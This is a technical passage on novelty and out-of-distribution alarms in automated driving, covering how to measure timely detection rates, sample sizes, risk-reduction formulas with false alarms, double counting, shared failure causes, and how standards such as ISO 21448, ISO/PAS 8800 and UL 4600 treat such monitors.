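The novelty detector removed more than 90% of the wrong boxes in both the developers' data and the verification data. It also removed 20 correct pedestrian detections from the developers' data and 2,762 from the verification data. The system still missed pedestrians within 50 metres in only 3.2% of images, below the 7% its requirement allows. But the losses were very uneven, which an average would not show. Of the additional misses in the verification data, 2,546 were of male figures, 13 were of female figures,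 and the rest were of children.

SMIRK also reacts to novelty in the opposite way to the taxi. It discards the unfamiliar object and does not brake for it, because the aim is to prevent false braking for cones and pyramids. In the simulator it successfully rejected every such shape on a collision course, but the same rule in the taxi would discard the tree trunk.

Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), uses a risk-coverage curve, which shows for each threshold what share of the input the software accepts and how often the network is wrong on that share. Safety engineers can read off the error rate at the threshold the vehicle will use, which AUROC does not allow. The studies in the thesis progress from small images to public driving datasets. The curve does not show how early an alarm fires, and Henriksson recommends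 further tests in real-world scenarios.

### A monitor that caught none of the hazardous misses

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that predicts from the driving conditions whether a camera-based detector will miss something. Its inputs are the weather, the type of road, the time of day and image properties such as brightness, blur and contrast. Software sorts these conditions into clusters and learns a readable rule for each. The clusters are fuzzy, so an image can belong partly to one. Two of the ten clusters, dark images on clear nights in the city and overcast days in the city, predicted unreliable detection, and Salvi and colleagues excluded them from the ODD.

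This monitor recognises bad conditions rather than novelty, but its measures, each a share of all test images, would also suit a novelty alarm.

- Safety gain is the share in which the detector makes an error and the monitor flags it.
- Residual hazard is the share in which the detector makes an error and the monitor stays silent.
- Availability cost is the share in which the monitor fires although the detector has made no error.

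Residual hazard leaves out how often the situation occurs on the road and how severe the outcome is, so it is not the same as residual risk.

Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with others on images from a public driving dataset. The table shows the results only for hazardous errors, which are missed cars in the area directly ahead.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
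|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupts the system, but it caught none of the hazardous misses and left the highest residual hazard in the table. Salvi and colleagues call this hazard comparable to that of the other monitors. They attribute the low gain to the restricted ODD, where the detector is already reliable and a monitor can improve little.

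There are too few hazardous misses to settle this. The published percentages imply about 13 for each trained monitor, in somewhat over 2,000 images. A monitor that caught none of 13 could still have a true catch rate as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The neural network caught 11 of 13, but it also fired on 77% of the images without a hazardous error, and a monitor that fired on 77% of images at random would catch ten of the 13 on average. The comparison is also weaker because the monitors apparently were not all tested on the same images. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for every monitor, but the sums range from 0.38% to 0.57%.

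Salvi and colleagues' use case contains a time limit that the benchmark does not test. The tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. The benchmark scores each image separately, so a flag on the last of the 14 images counts as much as a flag on the first.

### Moving a threshold to another condition

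With the same threshold on both datasets, SMIRK's novelty detector lost far more pedestrians on one of them. Patel and Jung (2026) systematically tested this kind of transfer for lidar in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*.

Their monitor compares four copies of PointPillars, a network that detects cars in lidar data. Each copy starts its training from different random values. If at least three of the four draw a box in roughly the same place, the software merges the boxes into one detection and gives it two scores. The spatial score is

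1 − (average overlap between the networks' boxes),

where overlap is the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together. The existence score is

1 − (average confidence of the four networks).

If three networks report a car with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth draws no box, the existence score is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4. The software rejects any detection that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the planner.

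The target was a limit on the share of wrong detections among those the software accepts, averaged over frames (single lidar point clouds). Before calculating any results, Patel and Jung fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added 5% and 10% as exploratory limits. This target is narrower than a timely detection rate because it concerns false cars that get through, and a trunk without a detection box would never receive a score.

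To choose a threshold, the researchers started with the strictest candidate and moved upwards for as long as the data showed, with 95% confidence, that the share of wrong detections stayed within the limit. They then applied the chosen threshold unchanged in another condition and calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The target was met if the whole interval lay at or below the limit and missed if the whole interval lay above it. Otherwise the result was undetermined.

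They transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. Repeating everything with five random divisions of the recordings gave 240 outcomes.

When each frame counted as an independent case, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decisive. At the 1% limit, the spatial threshold from nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five splits of the data, and some thresholds moved to a different distance failed in one or three of the five. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved from near to far distance or from clear weather to rain failed for at least one score in at least four of the five splits, while thresholds moved the opposite way held every time.

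The moved thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds that Patel and Jung chose in the same condition did little better, with medians of up to 33%. One moved threshold kept almost no correct detections but still met the limit, because a frame with no accepted detections contains no wrong ones. Patel and Jung therefore want every such result reported with its retention, the share of correct detections that remain.

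**AUROC.** The table shows four moves that broke the 10% limit in most or all of the five divisions.

| Move | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before any rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI, spatial score | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes, spatial score | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes, existence score | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial score | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

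AUROC fell with distance, as it should. In rain it rose slightly, although the average share of wrong detections that got through also rose, from 9% to 17%. The detector produced more wrong detections in rain and they were spread differently over the frames, but neither change affects AUROC. AUROC was much higher on KITTI than on nuScenes, yet a threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient for KITTI, because correct detections had a median spatial score of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. The threshold let through about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

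The frames are not really independent. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and its annotated frames are half a second apart, so consecutive frames show the same cars from nearly the same place. When Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording as one case, only five of the 240 outcomes were decisive. All five were on nuScenes at the 10% limit, and all met the target. The outcomes that had been failures when counted by frame became undetermined.

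Neither dataset had enough independent recordings to show that any of the three target limits was met. The 1% limit needs at least 299 recordings. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, of which 68 were available for choosing a threshold, and KITTI has 45 validation drives. Each half of the rain data had nine to 12 scenes.

The failures are probably still real for these detectors. Patel and Jung also ran a version that kept each recording entirely in one part of the data, and the consistent failures reappeared, so near-identical frames in both parts do not explain them. That version still counted frames, however, so its confidence levels are also too high. It is less clear how well the numbers apply to other detectors. The nuScenes networks had only about half of their usual training, and after the three-out-of-four vote they found 40% of the annotated cars, compared with 86% on KITTI.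 The rain scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so rain itself may not be the cause.

Developers can choose a separate threshold for each condition, but the vehicle must then detect which condition applies. Each detected box includes the distance, but identifying rain requires a signal that can be wrong. Developers can also look for one threshold that passes in every condition. For near and far distance, such a threshold never failed in the study, although it kept fewer of the nearby cars. Both remedies require a list of conditions to test, which cannot include unknown scenarios.

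### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that the alarm misses at most a share *α* of hazardous encounters. If the true miss rate were just above *α*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent cases would be about (1 − *α*)^*n*. At 95% confidence that chance must be no more than 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *α*).

For *α* = 10%, this gives 29 cases, all caught in time, and for 1% it gives 299. Each miss raises the number required, and the developer has to set the permitted number of misses before testing, for the same reason as in a validation drive.

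| Claim at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% missed | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At most 5% missed | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At most 1% missed | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Patel and Jung use the same rule for wrong detections. They need 368 cases rather than 299 to test a threshold at the 1% limit, because they split the 5% error between the two possible wrong conclusions.

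The number of test cases grows with the number of conditions. Three speeds and four kinds of light and weather make 12 combinations, and 29 cases in each comes to 348. If the safety argument relies on all 12 results at once, the developer must also divide the 5% error probability among them, which raises the requirement to 53 cases per combination and 636 in total. If the alarm catches every case, the developer can claim that it misses at most 10% of hazardous scenarios in each combination.

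Few alarms will catch everything, so a developer will more often start from a mixed result. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with assumed numbers for a stop-sign detector. In 100,000 test images with stop signs, the detector confidently misses 200 signs, and a monitor catches 85 of those failures. The observed detection rate is 42.5%, but it could differ in another sample of 200 failures.

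To be safe, the developer claims a lower rate. The lower bound *p* is the detection rate at which a result as good as 85 out of 200, or better, would occur only by rare luck. Kläs and colleagues ask for 99.99% confidence, so the luck must be a one-in-10,000 event:

P(at least 85 of 200 caught, if the true rate is *p*) = 0.0001.

Solving this gives *p* ≈ 0.30. At 95% confidence the bound would be about 0.37. If a taxi alarm fires in time in 50 of 100 independent staged encounters, the same method gives a rate of at least 41% at 95% confidence.

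The calculation treats the 200 failures as independent. If they came from 40 signs with five images each, and the monitor caught either all five images of a sign or none, the result would be 17 of 40 signs, and the lower bound at 99.99% confidence would drop from 0.30 to about 0.17.

Kläs and colleagues list further conditions for the test data. The developer must not have used the data for training or tuning, the data must represent the conditions of use, and the labels must be correct. Possible label errors make a failure target harder to meet. In their example, the detector meets a target of 0.2% if it misses fewer than 149 signs in the 100,000 images. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64.

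### Why the rate for unknown scenarios is an inference

Every novelty in a test is one that somebody chose, or at least recognised, so a measured timely detection rate describes those cases, and the rate for truly unknown scenarios is an inference from them. No sample size removes this gap. Kläs and colleagues make the same point about detectors for input from outside the intended scope. Developers have representative data from inside the scope and none from outside it, so they can measure false alarms but can't obtain an absolute detection rate. (They make an exception for simple checks of a listed condition, such as using GPS to tell whether a car has left the country it was designed for.)

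People who test a novelty alarm tend to pick things that look novel, which makes the test too easy. Area 3 also contains ordinary-looking hazards, such as the misread road sign. If a third of the unknown hazards look ordinary, an alarm that catches 80% of the strange objects in time and none of the ordinary-looking hazards catches 53% overall. Nobody knows the true proportion of ordinary-looking hazards, but leaving them out of the test set amounts to assuming that it is zero.

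The inference is stronger if the people who tune the alarm don't choose the cases. A separate team can pick the objects and keep them secret until the developers have fixed the threshold. In the SMIRK project, the separate team's data exposed the large loss of pedestrians. Hazards that nobody picked are better still, such as those revealed by a collision, a test driver's takeover or a random sample of recordings after the threshold was fixed. Engineers can run the alarm on the recording of the approach to each hazard and see whether it would have fired in time. Clips that a novelty detector selected don't count, because a similar score has already flagged them.

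How much the catch rate varies between types of hazard also affects what can be predicted for a new type. Suppose the test covers 20 unrelated types, from projecting loads to sinkholes, and the alarm catches between 70% and 85% of the encounters in each. A similar rate for the next type is then plausible. If the alarm instead always catches 15 types and never catches the other five, the average is 75%, but it could catch every encounter with the next type or none. For predicting the rate on a new type, the number of types tested is closer to the true sample size than the number of encounters, so 29 successful stops for three kinds of load provide little evidence about hazards other than loads.

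Evidence of the alarm's catch rate is weaker if the test objects are simple shapes in a simulator, if the developers adjusted the alarm after seeing the results, or if the tests covered only low speeds or clear weather. The developer also has to measure the rate again after retraining, which can change which inputs the alarm flags as unfamiliar.

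## Calculating the risk reduction and claiming it at release

At release, the developer compares the estimated risk from unknown hazardous scenarios with the acceptance criterion. A fair calculation includes both the reduction in that risk when a novelty alarm makes the taxi react in time and the risk added whenever the taxi reacts to something harmless.

### The formula

The calculation needs six quantities. The values here are invented.

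| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Rate of encounters with unknown hazardous scenarios | 1 per million km |
| *d* | Timely detection rate | 0.6 |
| *h*₀ | Chance of harm in an encounter without the reaction | 0.2 |
| *h*₁ | Chance of harm in an encounter with the reaction | 0.05 |
| *f* | Rate of false alarms | 1 per 1,000 km |
| *g* | Chance of harm per false alarm | 1 in 100,000 |

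In 10 million km the fleet has ten encounters. The alarm fires in time in six of them, which leads to 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 harmful events. It fails in the other four, which leads to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The fleet also has 10,000 false alarms, which add 0.1. The total is 1.2 harmful events, compared with 2.0 without the alarm. Per kilometre, the formula is

risk = *r* × [(1 − *d*) × *h*₀ + *d* × *h*₁] + *f* × *g*.

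The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table gives harmful events per 10 million km.

| Case | From encounters | From false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Alarm with the example values | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| *g* ten times higher | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| *d* = 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Alarm that only saves a recording | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

If harm from a false alarm is ten times more likely, the taxi is slightly more dangerous with the alarm than without it. An alarm that only saves a recording leaves the encounter unchanged, so *h*₁ equals *h*₀ and the developer can claim no risk reduction from it at release. The recording may make later software safer, but the developer would have to claim that improvement separately, at a later date.

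The alarm reduces risk only if *r* × *d* × (*h*₀ − *h*₁) is greater than *f* × *g*. With the other example values, the fleet must meet unknown hazardous scenarios more often than once per 9 million km. If engineers find and fix hazards until the rate is one per 10 million km, the risk is 0.20 without the alarm and 0.21 with it. The same alarm can therefore reduce risk early on and slightly increase it later. A high estimate of *r* is cautious for the total risk but overstates the alarm's benefit.

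The formula treats *r* and *f* as rates and *d* as a probability. Kläs and colleagues note that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions, makes the same distinction. It sets a failure rate for continuous functions and a failure probability for functions that work on demand, such as a manual shutdown. They add that software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. The probability in *d* therefore comes from the mix of encounters, so playing one recording of a trunk to the alarm 100 times counts as one test.

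### Choosing cautious values

If the alarm fires in time in 60 of 100 independent staged encounters, the true rate for such encounters is at least 51% at 95% confidence. Using that lower bound raises the calculated risk from 1.2 to 1.3. If a third of the unknown hazards also look ordinary and the alarm catches none of those, *d* falls to 34% and the risk rises to 1.6, which eliminates half of the original reduction.

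Kläs and colleagues would be stricter. They recommend advanced detectors for input outside the intended scope as a last line of defence, but question giving them any credit in a quantitative argument. In their example, a stop-sign detector may confidently miss at most 0.2% of signs. They assume that 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended scope and count all of these as failures, which leaves 0.15% for failures in testing. A monitor with a proven detection rate of 30% within the scope raises this allowance to 0.21%. A GPS check that nearly always detects when the car has left Germany raises it to 0.25%. They give no credit to a detector that only checks whether input resembles the test data.

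The objection is sound, because nobody can sample the unknown scenarios to measure *d*. Discounting *d* for ordinary-looking hazards answers it only partly, because the discount is also a guess. The developer's claim is safest if the taxi meets the criterion with *d* set to zero. The alarm can still appear in the safety argument without a number. Kläs and colleagues divide the argument into two branches, one showing that a numerical target is met and the other that the developer has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. An alarm with weak evidence fits the second branch. The harm from false alarms belongs in the numerical branch even then, so the example risk is 2.1 with *d* at zero.

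*g* is much harder to measure than *f*. A drive of 30 million km with the reaction switched on would include about 30,000 false alarms. If none of them harmed anyone, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that *g* is at most 1 in 10,000, and that value makes the alarm harmful overall. Showing 1 in 100,000 by driving alone would take 300 million km. The developer therefore has to estimate *g* by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to harm, as for false emergency braking. If a car is close behind in one false alarm out of five, its driver fails to stop in one of 200 such cases, and one in 100 of the resulting crashes is bad enough to count, then *g* is 1 in 100,000.

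"Bad enough to count" must mean the same thing throughout the formula. A developer who counts only deaths in *h*₀ but includes dented bumpers in *g* is adding different kinds of harm. It is better to calculate the risk separately for each severity level.

Averaging the chance of harm over all encounters can also give the wrong result. Suppose half of the encounters have a 35% chance of harm and half have a 5% chance, which averages to 20%. The alarm catches every mild encounter and one in five of the severe ones, so *d* is still 60%. If the reaction cuts the chance of harm to a quarter for both kinds, the encounters cause 1.55 harmful events per 10 million km, not the 1.1 calculated from the averages. The formula gives the right answer only if *h*₀ describes the encounters that the alarm misses (35%) and *h*₁ those that it catches (2.5%).

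Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, found a comparable problem when testing Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a path from camera images and writes a short explanation. They disturbed the images from 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways and measured how far the planned path moved. When the explanation changed, strong noise and excessive brightness moved the path by similar average amounts (23.3 and 21.0 metres on their measure). But 7.5% of these noise cases fell into the two most severe of six bands, compared with 4.9% of the brightness cases.

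They also found that the model's tolerance for noise is a poor guide to how badly it fails. The model tolerated more noise on stop-signal clips than on lane-keeping clips, but the share of severe failures was about four times as large there. Priyadershi and Frtunikj had no collision data, so the bands are only a proxy for harm. Their results are still a good reason to estimate *h*₀ and *h*₁ separately for different kinds of scenario.

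### Counting the alarm twice

If the fleet drives 30 million km with the alarm and its reaction switched on and no harmful event occurs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the complete taxi causes at most one such event per 10 million km. That result already includes any encounter in which the alarm stopped the taxi in time.

If the developer then deducts 40% for the alarm, as in the fall from 2.0 to 1.2, the claimed risk becomes 0.6 per 10 million km. Showing that rate by driving would take about 50 million km, so the developer is claiming credit for 20 million km it did not drive.

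| Alarm during the test drive | What the drive measures | Deduction for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Off, or scoring images without a reaction | The taxi without the alarm | Once, after adding the harm from false alarms |
| Reaction switched on | The complete taxi, including false alarms | None |
| Reaction on for part of the distance | A mixture | Only for the kilometres without the reaction |

If the developer wants to claim a separate risk reduction, it is usually best to have the alarm score images without triggering a reaction. Engineers can then see what the taxi would have done without help and whether the alarm would have fired in time.

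Double counting is easier to miss when the developer uses the same novelty score before and after release. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) connects this kind of detection with the need to handle novel situations throughout a system's lifecycle. A developer may well use one score both to search old recordings and to raise alarms on the road. The search then removes the hazards that the alarm is good at catching.

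Suppose there are 100 equally frequent types of unknown hazard, and the score flags 60 of them. The search finds 30 of those 60, and engineers fix them. The score flags 30 of the 70 types that remain, so *d* falls from 60% to 43%. The developer can claim the drop in *r* from 1 to 0.7 per million km, but must also use the lower *d*. The risk is then 1.05 per 10 million km, whereas keeping *d* at 60% would understate it as 0.87.

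### When the detector and the alarm fail together

The timely detection rate covers only encounters that would be hazardous without the alarm, so measuring it on unfamiliar objects in general can give a very different figure.

Suppose a test uses 1,000 strange objects. The taxi handles 900 of them safely without help and would hit the other 100. The alarm fires in time for 880 of the 900 and for 20 of the 100. Only the 100 objects the taxi would hit count towards *d*, so *d* is 20% and the real risk is 1.8 per 10 million km. Using the alarm's 90% rate for all 1,000 objects in the formula instead would give 0.75.

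This can happen because the detector and the alarm often share a cause of failure.

| Shared cause | How both fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The same camera | Low sun hides the trunk from both | A score that also uses lidar or radar |
| The same network features | The features barely register the trunk, so the detector draws no box and the score stays low | A separate network for the alarm |
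| The same development images | Many images show projecting loads, but the labels cover only the trailers, so the detector learns to ignore the loads and the alarm treats them as familiar | Checks of the labels, and test objects from another team |
| The same computer | A heavy load delays both | Reserved computing time, and a reaction if the score arrives late |

The labelling error in the row on images is probably the hardest problem to notice, and more data would not help because the new images would have the same error.

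The weaker targets that ISO 21448 allows for redundant channels do not fit the alarm well. Betschinske and colleagues explain that each channel must be able to do the job alone, and that the developer must show the channels are independent or account for their dependence in the statistics. A lidar check that finds solid objects could qualify as a second channel for finding obstacles, but a novelty alarm does not because it cannot find the trunk. Betschinske and colleagues also expect that developers can usually apply the method only to parts of a function, since a fully independent channel for something as complex as emergency braking is seldom affordable.

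Monitoring at several levels can reduce dependence on a single score. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025) recommends checks on the AI component, the system around it and the whole vehicle. The paper tests four out-of-distribution detection methods on a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. No method detected every kind of disturbance. All four missed some brief faults, but the network coped with them. A constant offset in the measurements was more serious because it could make the network's errors too large, and even the best method detected it inadequately. The paper suggests ordinary sanity checks for offsets. A motor is much simpler than a street, but the results show that an alarm's missed detections matter only where the function also fails.

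### Whether an alarm can replace test kilometres

With the reaction switched on throughout the drive, the alarm improves the chance of passing but doesn't change the required distance. If the alarm cuts a taxi's risk from 0.2 to 0.12 events per 10 million km, the chance of covering 30 million km without an event rises from 55% to 70%.

The developer can drive a shorter distance if the reaction stays off during the test and the alarm's effect is added afterwards. Suppose the criterion allows one harmful event per 10 million km. With *h*₀ at 0.2 and no alarm, the taxi is allowed to encounter one unknown hazardous scenario per 2 million km, and the usual test-distance formula requires about 6 million km without an encounter. With *d* at 34% and the harm from false alarms included, the tolerated rate rises to one per 1.7 million km, and the required distance falls to about 5 million km.

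That saving is too large, because it combines a 95% bound on *r* with a 95% bound on *d*. If either bound may be wrong 5% of the time, the developer can be sure of only 90% confidence in the result. Splitting a 5% error evenly between the two bounds raises the distance to 6.2 million km, which is more than without the alarm. An uneven split works better. With 4.5 percentage points for the drive and half a point for the alarm test, *d* falls to about 30% and the distance is 5.4 million km. (The other values are assumed to be cautious already.)

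The alarm therefore saves 600,000 km of driving, or 12 days for a hundred cars that each drive 500 km a day. To claim this saving, the developer has to stage 100 independent encounters and defend every number in the formula. Even if the alarm always fired in time, the developer would still have to drive about 1.7 million km, because the taxi would sometimes cause harm despite reacting.

An alarm can justify a modest cut in test kilometres, but only when *d* is high, the evidence for that value is strong and the reaction nearly always works. If any of these conditions is not met, driving more test kilometres is simpler and more convincing.

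### What an assessor should require

The assessor, someone outside the development team who reviews the safety argument, should check six conditions before accepting any credit for the alarm.

| Condition | What the developer should show |
|---|---|
| A specified reaction | What the taxi does after an alarm, at each speed and on each type of road, and what it does if that fails |
| A proven time budget | Measured delays from the first image to full braking, at the highest permitted speed and with the computer under load |
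| A lower bound on *d* | Independent hazardous encounters that the alarm's developers did not choose, and a discount for ordinary-looking hazards |
| A bound on harm from false alarms | A measured *f*, and a value for *g* with evidence for each step |
| Limited shared causes of failure | An analysis of shared sensors, features, data and computing, and a *d* measured where the detector fails |
| A frozen threshold or a controlled change process | The exact software version, and new tests after any change that affects the score, the detector or the reaction |

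Developers will often want to change the threshold, for example because passengers complain about needless braking. Suppose raising it halves false alarms to one per 2,000 km but lowers *d* from 0.6 to 0.4. The ride is smoother, but the risk rises from 1.2 to 1.45 per 10 million km. In this example, losing one percentage point of *d* cancels the benefit of removing one false alarm every 6,700 km. The developer can still raise the threshold, but must first calculate the new risk and repeat the tests.

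A frozen threshold can also stop working when the conditions change. Patel and Jung conclude that a target met in one condition counts as evidence for another only after a test in that other condition. If the threshold fails in rain, for instance, they suggest restricting the ODD or adding a safety measure elsewhere in the vehicle as alternatives to a separate threshold for rain. If the test is inconclusive, the developer should treat the condition as unverified. An assessor can apply the same rule to *d* and refuse credit for night driving if all the staged encounters took place in daylight.

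When the alarm makes the software discard detections, the assessor also needs a figure for missed objects. Patel and Jung propose a separate target, stated as the minimum share of real cars whose detections must reach the planner.

### A defensible claim and an indefensible one

With the numbers from the 5.4-million-km drive, a developer could write:

> This claim covers software release 12 within its ODD at up to 50 km/h, with the detector, alarm and braking reaction unchanged. Unknown hazardous scenarios and false alarms together cause at most one harmful event per 10 million km, with 95% confidence. The fleet drove 5.4 million representative kilometres with the reaction switched off and met no unknown hazardous scenario. The developer assumes that the alarm fires in time in 30% of such encounters, based on 60 successes in 100 independent staged encounters and the assumption that one unknown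 hazard in three looks ordinary and goes undetected. The developer cautiously estimates the chance of harm at 20% without the reaction, 5% with it and 1 in 100,000 per false alarm. The developer has not counted the alarm's risk reduction anywhere else and does not treat any scenario as known because of the alarm.

An assessor can check every step of this claim, but its margin is very thin. Without the alarm, the same drive would support a limit of 1.1 events per 10 million km, so the release depends on the alarm. If 40% of unknown hazards look ordinary, instead of a third, *d* falls to 28% and the taxi no longer meets the criterion. An assessor could reasonably ask for 6.7 million km, which would support the release with no credit for the alarm and the harm from its false alarms still counted. The hundred cars could drive the extra distance in less than a month.

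Another developer might write:

> The alarm recognises 90% of unfamiliar objects and has therefore turned 90% of unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. The fleet drove 5.4 million km with the alarm active and had no hazardous event. After a further 90% reduction for the alarm, the remaining risk is 0.1 harmful events per 10 million km.

The 90% covers all unfamiliar objects, including those that the detector handles, so it is not a timely detection rate. Nobody has identified any of the scenarios, so they all remain unknown. The drive already included the alarm's effect, so the further reduction counts that effect twice. The claim also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the reaction always works. It gives no speed or software version, so an assessor couldn't tell when it stops applying.

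### Runtime monitoring in three other standards

A developer might also cite documents other than ISO 21448 for credit. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems as a whole, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products that no human supervises.

| Document | Main use in a release argument | Place for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Evidence about the AI component | Measures during operation, and the assurance argument |
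| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Evidence about the whole driving system and its operation | Design, validation, field monitoring and change management |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | A structured case that the product is safe enough | Support for a claim about unknown hazards |

ISO/PAS 8800 applies most directly to the alarm. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk (ISO, 2024). A presentation by the software company Jama Software (2025) lists a clause called "Measures during operation" and a separate clause on the assurance argument. The company notes that developers should use ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The trade publication All About Industries counts runtime safeguards and operational monitoring as evidence under ISO/PAS 8800, alongside requirements, datasets and test results. BSI's *Use case application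 of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) gives a worked example, applying the framework to an object detector.

Patel and Jung cite two requirements from ISO/PAS 8800 that are directly relevant to the formula. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible input, the developer must identify this and report it to the team that builds the surrounding system. A supplier whose alarm works only in daylight would therefore have to tell the vehicle manufacturer. ISO/PAS 8800 also treats nearly identical images in training and test data as a lack of independence, which would rule out many easy ways of getting a high *d*. However, ISO does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so the developer has to justify the choice of novelty score.

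ISO's table of contents for ISO/TS 5083 has no heading for runtime monitoring on the vehicle, but it lists sections on field monitoring, change management and validation by calculating collision rates, and an annex on AI safety. A developer could use the collision-rate section for the risk formula and the change-management section for the frozen threshold. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft that considered about the same amount of road testing appropriate for current level 2 systems and for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. The draft's suggestion does not justify shortening the road testing because the vehicle has an alarm.

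UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built on claims and focuses mainly on the quality of the argument. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause is a requirement followed by prompts, or points for the developer to consider. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told the magazine that nobody can simply pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it. The scope text on the online store of ANSI, the American standards body, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient and the prompt lists as incomplete. Addressing a prompt about monitoring therefore does not by itself justify claiming a reduction in risk.

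The software company Perforce says in *What Is UL 4600?* that the standard includes practices for dealing with "unknown unknowns" in the safety argument and for ensuring that a driverless vehicle can mitigate faults. An alarm could support both, but the developer would still need evidence for *d* and for the reaction.

Borg and colleagues note that ISO 21448 sets high-level requirements for a safety case but lets each organisation decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. For SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian braking system, they used AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence for a machine-learning component. The resulting safety case was large, even though they deliberately kept the ODD minimal.

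## Turning alarms from the road into known scenarios

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 governs how the developer handles alarms and other signals from vehicles in service. It covers topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing SOTIF errors in AI-based driving, describes how issues found in operation are fed back into the earlier SOTIF activities. An alarm can therefore lead the developer to change the specification and repeat the analysis and testing that follow from it.

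### From a recording to a new release

The developer could take ten steps to deal with the taxi's alarm that fired 30 metres from the tree trunk. In the table, "acceptable" means that the risk from the scenario meets the acceptance criterion, either because the taxi now handles the scenario or because the scenario is rare enough.

| Step | What the developer does | Status of the scenario afterwards |
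|---|---|---|
| Record | Saves the sensor data, the planned path and the software version | Unknown |
| Filter | Discards clearly harmless alarms and keeps this one | Unknown |
| Group | Files it with other alarms near odd-looking trailers | Unknown |
| Reproduce | Replays the approach without the reaction and sees the taxi stop under the trunk | Known and hazardous |
| Identify the triggering condition | Varies the load's length and height until the collision disappears | Known and hazardous |
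| Evaluate the risk | Estimates how often taxis meet such loads and how badly it ends | Known and hazardous, or known and acceptable if the risk already meets the criterion |
| Restrict the fleet | Makes every taxi stop eight metres behind any trailer | Known and hazardous, with less exposure |
| Correct | Changes the detector or the planner | Known and hazardous |
| Retest | Repeats the trunk tests and the older ones on the new software | Known and hazardous, because the fleet still has the old software |
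| Release | Updates every taxi and keeps watching | Known and acceptable, if the correction works on the road |

If an engineer reviews the recording and suspects a collision hazard, the developer can restrict the fleet that afternoon, before completing the steps above and while the scenario is still unknown. The developer can lift the restriction if the replay shows that the scenario is harmless.

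Once the taxi brakes for the alarm, its cameras no longer show what would have happened if it hadn't braked. The taxi should therefore save the path it was planning just before the alarm, along with several seconds of raw data from before the score rose. Engineers can then simulate the rest of the drive from that point with the reaction switched off.

To evaluate the risk, the developer needs the entries in the discovery record, including frequency, and a limit to compare them with. A limit for a single component can be hard to find. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They complain that, for level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests deriving component performance requirements from a vehicle-level risk criterion but is vague about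 how to do it. A developer who learns that the detector misses one projecting load in five must still work out how many such misses the taxi's overall risk limit allows.

### Three hundred alarms a day

A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 300 km a day covers 300,000 km. With one alarm per 1,000 km, the developer receives 300 alarms every day. If the fleet meets one unknown hazardous scenario per million km and the alarm catches 60% of them in time, the number of alarms that matter is

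0.3 encounters a day × 0.6 = 0.18 a day,

or one every five or six days. About one alarm in 1,700 matters.

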